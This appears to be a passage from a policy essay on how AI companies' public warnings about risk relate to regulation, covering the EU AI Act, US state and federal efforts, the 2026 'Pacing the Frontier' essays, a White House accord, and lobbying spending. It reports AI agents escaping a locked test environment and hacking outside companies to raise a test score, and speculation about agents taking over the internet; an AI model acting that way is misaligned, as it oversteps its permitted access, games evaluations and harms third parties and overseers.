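The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement. On 24 May 2023, six days before the statement, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he withdrew the threat two days later. TIME reported the next month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk.

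The final act set separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. A code of practice written with the Commission's support explains how to comply. Most large American developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

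Measured from the extinction statement, the lags are short compared with those for lead or tobacco.

| Rule | Start date | Months after 30 May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs (since revoked) | 28 January 2024 (deadline in the order) | 8 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 26 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 31 |
| EU power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 38 |
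| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 43 |
| US federal statute on frontier AI | None by early December 2026 | More than 42 |

The table has to start from public acknowledgment, which makes the companies look better than they should. The warnings can't be credited with Europe's law, which was already under way, although they may have helped persuade negotiators to add a stricter tier for the largest models in December 2023. ChatGPT's sudden popularity explains that tier at least as well. The case for influence is stronger in California, where the bill's main requirement came from the companies' own practice and Anthropic openly supported the bill.

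### Washington from 2025 to June 2026

Federal politicians spent much of 2025 arguing over whether to block state AI laws. In March OpenAI asked the White House for a federal framework that would exempt companies from state AI bills in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the government. In May the House passed a bill that would block most state regulation of AI for ten years. Amodei publicly opposed the measure in June because Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state ones, and on 1 July the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

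The administration became more involved in 2026, after Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine models before release. The review was voluntary, and many Democrats called it insufficient, according to Quartz.

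Amodei called the order an incremental step. The same month, Anthropic published a proposal for Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The requirement would apply only to developers that had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research. The tests would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up AI research. Quartz reported that fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, so they could be far larger than California's. Anthropic accepted federal preemption of state rules only if the federal law was at least as strict as its proposal.

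### The alarms of summer 2026

Until then the companies had mostly warned about what future models might do. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was publicly acknowledging a specific harm, though the victims were other companies and it could hardly have kept the incident quiet for long. Altman paused some of the company's model training.

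Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international system for slowing AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said that competition kept any one company from slowing down alone. Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down and that OpenAI had helped word the petition, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

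More warnings came in the days before Amodei's September essay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent answered that the United States could not pause because China would not.

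On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.

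He gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He also wrote that the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. Altman endorsed the essay within hours.

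Two weeks later the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, months passed between internal warning and public acknowledgment in this case, compared with decades for cigarettes and PFAS.

### The accord of 29 September

Senators were already negotiating a safety bill when Amodei's essay appeared. On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the bill as the most likely route to legislation that year but reported disputes over how far it should go. Four days later, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting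 guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president who still opposed regulation.

On 29 September Trump met the executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the signatories were:

- Donald Trump
- Dario Amodei, Anthropic
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
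- Sundar Pichai, Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta
- Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX
- Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI

The one-page document sets out four layers of control. Each company agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to judge whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to assess what internal and external auditors report. The fourth layer appears to be the internal auditors. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

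The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint about ten people to watch over it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a set of voluntary commitments. The text says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but sets no date or condition for doing so.

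The signatories and the White House disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence".

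The timing only partly supports the idea that the accord stopped a law, as Ethyl's halt may have helped to do in 1925. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported the breakdown on the morning of 29 September, hours before Trump announced the accord. Senators knew the White House meeting was coming and may have held back because of it, but their earlier disputes and Trump's opposition are enough to explain the delay.

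Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, also tried to pass an AI safety bill at about that time. A Republican objection had blocked it by 1 October, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*. Two of his other bills passed. Warner seems to have used a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill without a recorded vote if no senator objects, so the objection shows that at least one Republican opposed the bill but not how a majority would have voted.

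The accord probably did more to shape what came afterward. It gave the administration an answer to critics who said it was doing nothing, and it included a voluntary version of the audits that OpenAI had reportedly resisted in state bills. It also covered nearly all the leading American developers, and Malhotra and colleagues found that industry-wide promises reduce support for a law the most. But unlike the makers of leaded gasoline, some signatories kept asking for the law that the accord might have forestalled.

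### The appeals of 30 November

Four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the leaders of three frontier AI companies made new appeals within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could block training as well as releases, which goes beyond what Amodei had asked for in June.

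His view of state law had also shifted. He now wanted any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and he said that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Philip Morris took the opposite position in 2001, when it was ready to fight any attempt to repeal federal preemption.

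Anthropic had already acted on some of this by starting to work with embedded evaluators, pushing back its release schedule and delaying the start of training its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen also noted reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely, and Amodei partly confirmed those reports.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each new threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

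The two appeals differ on enforcement. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described OpenAI's proposal as one for AI labs to agree on among themselves, which would make it voluntary unless a government enforced it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since having to justify crossing a threshold does constrain a company if someone outside it judges the justification. But limits that "evolve" could rise as fast as the models improve.

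Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call that day for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Sacks objected that startups could not afford Amodei's rules.

### Where the rules stood in early December

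Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the United States. The binding American rules on frontier AI were still state rules, which mostly concern disclosure.

Europe had gone further, giving the European Commission the power since 2 August to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict a model's sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

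If the investigations open, they will be the most direct case so far of an AI company's admission leading to regulatory action. They would apply an existing law, much as Goodrich's report on vinyl chloride let OSHA use powers Congress had already granted. One obstacle, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026), is that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers this kind of testing.

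Britain is seeking an international agreement first. Burnham plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that it should come after the international principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Countries that signed such principles would still need national laws to punish companies for ignoring them.

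The prospects for a federal law improved in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas on AI (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026), and subpoenas could reveal some of the internal evidence that has so far come out only through leaks. A bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

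## Why AI companies warn, and how far the earlier cases apply

A company's motive for warning about its product is a separate question from the warning's effect on the law. Liggett admitted in 1997 that smoking causes cancer because lawsuits could have bankrupted it, and its admission still weakened the rest of the industry. The biologists who paused gene splicing in 1974 had little to gain, and no federal statute followed. Some people who distrust the AI companies also separate the two questions. In Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the digital rights group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody should trust the industry to regulate itself, but that Congress should act on the danger anyway. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the British politician Darren Jones wrote that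 the warnings might be real or "marketing hype" before the companies go public, and that governments had to step in "either way".

Motive still helps predict what the companies will do once there is a real bill. A company that warns to raise money has less reason to keep warning after it has the money, and one that wants to burden its rivals will drop its support if the bill burdens it instead.

### Regulatory capture

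VandeHei and Allen reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that a large lab selling one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but a firm making many small custom models can't. Sacks had made a similar complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic in November 2025 of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

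Some of the evidence fits the view that AI companies warn for commercial advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic wants the government to require the testing and auditing it already does, which is what a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would want. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on everyone's pace also keeps the leader in front, and Karpf thinks that Anthropic is the leader. LeCun has a point about open models. A developer cannot recall weights it has published, so a rule against dangerous releases would burden open developers more heavily. LeCun has his own interest, however, since he now runs a $3 billion AI company.

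Other evidence fits the capture explanation badly. Anthropic's June proposal covered only developers with large revenues or research budgets, so a startup would have been exempt however large its model. Amodei's November plan also left companies exposed to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, which a company seeking protection would normally oppose. Capture probably explains some features of Anthropic's requests, but not why they have become stricter.

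### Publicity before a stock listing

The Associated Press analysis that ABC News carried in September suggested that the companies stood to gain from the midterm elections and their planned stock listings. It argued that they used Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public while telling investors about a $30 trillion market, and concludes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

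This explains the timing and tone of some statements better than it explains the warnings themselves, which began years before any listing was near. It is also unclear whether the warnings help to sell shares. Saying that a model is powerful enough to be dangerous may impress customers, but asking that the government be able to block its release should worry investors. City AM described the AI warning as dogging Anthropic's push for a listing. OpenAI has paused some training and Anthropic has delayed its next model by six weeks. Both steps set the companies back, though six weeks is a small delay if it reassures the public. Their willingness to slow down will be better tested after the listings, when shareholders can object.

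### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers, including military AI that already helps to kill people. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, makes a fuller case. Kayser-Bril argues that cigarette companies responded to unwelcome evidence by calling for more research, while AI companies divert attention to threats that have not happened yet. Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and by his account none of them stopped. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised the industry's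 voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks they more likely saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

The public does not seem to be distracted from present problems, as Hoes and Gilardi's experiment found. The evidence on legislators is mixed. When the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, it kept the rules on present uses such as hiring and added duties for the largest models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on present uses but not the duties for the largest models, as one would expect if legislators were distracted. But the Commission mainly blamed late technical standards, and companies had also complained about the cost. In the United States, all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted measures, according to Rogelberg. Many of those bills concerned present problems such as deepfakes, so legislators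 have evidently not lost interest in them.

In the 1950s, power companies and reactor makers told Congress that they could not afford the worst accident, and got a cap on their liability. Kayser-Bril is therefore not quite right when he also says that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. The precedent is uncomfortable for the AI companies because it shows that an industry can describe a disaster accurately and still profit from the law that follows.

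### Sincere belief

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the cynical explanations for AI companies' warnings are all false. He cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, turned to the same cause that year.

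These examples show that the warnings are plausible, but an executive could still repeat them for cynical reasons. Alexander's evidence about when executives gave these warnings bears more directly on motive. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion of the risks from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. That year Page Hedley, an adviser he had hired, proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. In February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence.

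Some individuals have risked money to express their views. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. By the logic of Denicolò's signaling model, a warning from someone who took that risk is more credible than one from a chief executive whose company is growing.

There is a strong case that Amodei is sincere. Karpf, one of his harsher critics, accepts that he is, though he does not extend the same trust to Altman or Musk. But a sincere belief in the danger does not determine which laws a person will support or how a company will behave under competition. Altman has warned of the danger since 2015, yet by 2025 he opposed requiring government approval before a release. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen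 how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Amodei said the same week that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". When Anthropic amended a core safety principle, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety".

### Amodei's comparison with cigarettes and opioids

Amodei gave his own explanation in a CBS News interview, *Anthropic knows AI comes with risks*, which aired on 60 Minutes on 16 November 2025. He said that if AI companies did not talk about the risks, they could end up like the cigarette and opioid companies, which knew of dangers but did not talk about them or prevent them.

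This is a good argument for speaking, but it leaves out what happened later in both cases. Philip Morris did eventually speak out, and spent nine years asking for a law while it kept selling cigarettes. Purdue conceded within five years of launching OxyContin that people were abusing it, then promised monitoring that it later lied about. Amodei accuses those companies of both staying silent and failing to prevent harm, and speaking out answers only the first charge. He seems to accept this. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he answered the charge of "safety theater" by saying that people can verify some of Anthropic's claims now, while others "will depend on the future".

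### Whether the lobbying matches the warnings

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, wrote in a post on X quoted by Axios that tech companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. That claim can be tested. Lobbying spending is public, and it has risen quickly. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, covers the first half of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the US watchdog group POGO, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) cover the third quarter.

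| Spender | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | $2.22 million, nearly double |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $3.53 million, nearly triple |
| Google | January–June 2026 | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January–June 2026 | About $5 million |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | About $7.5 million, up 61% in a year |

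*OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent more on lobbying than Nvidia in the second quarter. These totals can't show whether the companies mean what they say, because US lobbying reports list the subjects and bills a company raised but not which side it took. The Financial Times described the spending as an effort to limit regulation, while POGO noted that some companies favor more oversight.

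Election spending is larger than lobbying spending and more revealing. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs AI regulation, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. That $40 million is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. Leading the Future, a political group on the other side, is backed by investors in OpenAI, and its founding donors also included Brockman.

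The two groups took opposite sides in Bores's race for Congress. Earle (2026) reports in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups affiliated with Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost the Democratic primary. Anthropic's money supported the candidate who wrote a binding rule on Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a secret wish to avoid such rules. It is compatible with a wish to burden competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the Post that regulation benefits a company when it "hinders your competitors".

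OpenAI does worse on this test. It opposed California's SB 1047 and asked the White House to exempt it from state AI bills, and Bores accuses it of fighting audits in Massachusetts. OpenAI's president helped fund Leading the Future, the group that campaigned against Bores, and later co-signed an appeal for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI's defenders could say that it prefers national rules to state ones, and that the group is separate from the company despite the president's funding.

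There is still little academic work on the industry's influence. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and fewer mentioned direct advocacy. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, but Sacks uses the term for rules that are too strict. Interviews with experts can't measure how often either kind of capture happens.

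### How AI differs from the earlier cases

AI companies say publicly that their products may be catastrophic, so nobody needs a lawsuit or a leak to learn of their concern. In the forestalling model, this makes a campaign easier to organize and should bring a law sooner. Critics reply that the companies admit only the distant hazard. Kayser-Bril points to a trial in early 2026 over whether social media is addictive, where experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products. Americans knew about global warming for decades before the first federal limits on carbon dioxide, so public knowledge of AI's hazards probably hastens a law only a little.

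**Much of the harm is still ahead**, which will probably delay a law. OSHA cut the limit on vinyl chloride within weeks of Goodrich's report of three deaths, whereas Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. His case rests on what more capable agents could do later. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead. From 9 December, Europe will apply strict liability to standalone software. But liability requires an injured plaintiff and a company that can pay, and the reactor builders of the 1950s knew they could not pay for the worst accident.

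Shoker and Khlaaf reply that many people have already been harmed. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes, and someone recently used it to steal Mexican government data. If legislators listen to those victims, they could quickly pass laws against present harms, though a law on fraud would not limit the training of stronger models.

**Rivals make the same admission.** Cigarette companies denied the hazard together for four decades, and each defection weakened them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now broadly acknowledge the same hazards, so opponents of regulation can't easily tell Congress that the leading companies think rules unworkable. But companies that agree can also offer a joint voluntary accord, and in Malhotra and colleagues' surveys that kind of step lowered demand for a law the most. It is therefore hard to say whether their agreement will hasten or delay regulation.

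Sacks replies that companies don't need a law if they can agree among themselves. In remarks quoted by Constantin, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to pursue it, and accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The EPA's 2006 program for PFOA suggests a middle course, in which competitors cut the same chemicals at the agency's request, but the program also made a binding rule easier to postpone.

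**The government opposes binding rules and cites China.** This delays a federal law more than anything else on the list. Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. President George W. Bush took similar positions. He rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because it exempted China, and his administration threatened to veto the tobacco bill that Philip Morris supported. That bill passed within a year of the next president taking office.

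Critics add that the companies helped develop this argument. Amodei still says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, which is also the administration's reason for refusing to slow down. He answers that pacing and export controls can go together, and he welcomed the White House's new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If the two governments can share these reports, the claim that any limit would help China becomes harder to defend.

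**Outsiders cannot easily check the evidence.** Any epidemiologist could study smokers, but only the developers can study an unreleased model. This should delay and weaken rules, as it did with lead, where Ethyl's own doctor produced most of the research for forty years. Anthropic's answer is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Karpf doubts that this will work, because bank supervisors have power only through the law, and evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers do will eventually apply for engineering jobs. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. Sacks, who disagrees with Karpf about most of this, also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei suggests.

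A US agency already tests some models, but companies submit them voluntarily. City AM cites a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic. But anyone can test a model once it is on sale, an advantage that outsiders lacked with PFAS.

**The product changes within months.** Cigarettes and CFCs stayed much the same for decades, so rules that came late still fitted them. Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving, and notes that in four years AI went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A lag of 31 months would be short for a chemical, but it covers several generations of AI models. Rapid change is likely to delay detailed rules, because legislators fear writing ones that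 will soon be out of date. Sacks's complaint about the 10²⁵ threshold partly reflects this concern.

However, companies that want no rule can always say it is too early to write one. The usual response is to regulate the process instead of the product. Limits on PFOA, one of the PFAS chemicals, applied to a single product and so did nothing about GenX, which replaced it. The NIH did better with its gene-splicing guidelines, which it kept revising, but it controlled the laboratories' funding, and no American agency has comparable power over Anthropic or OpenAI.
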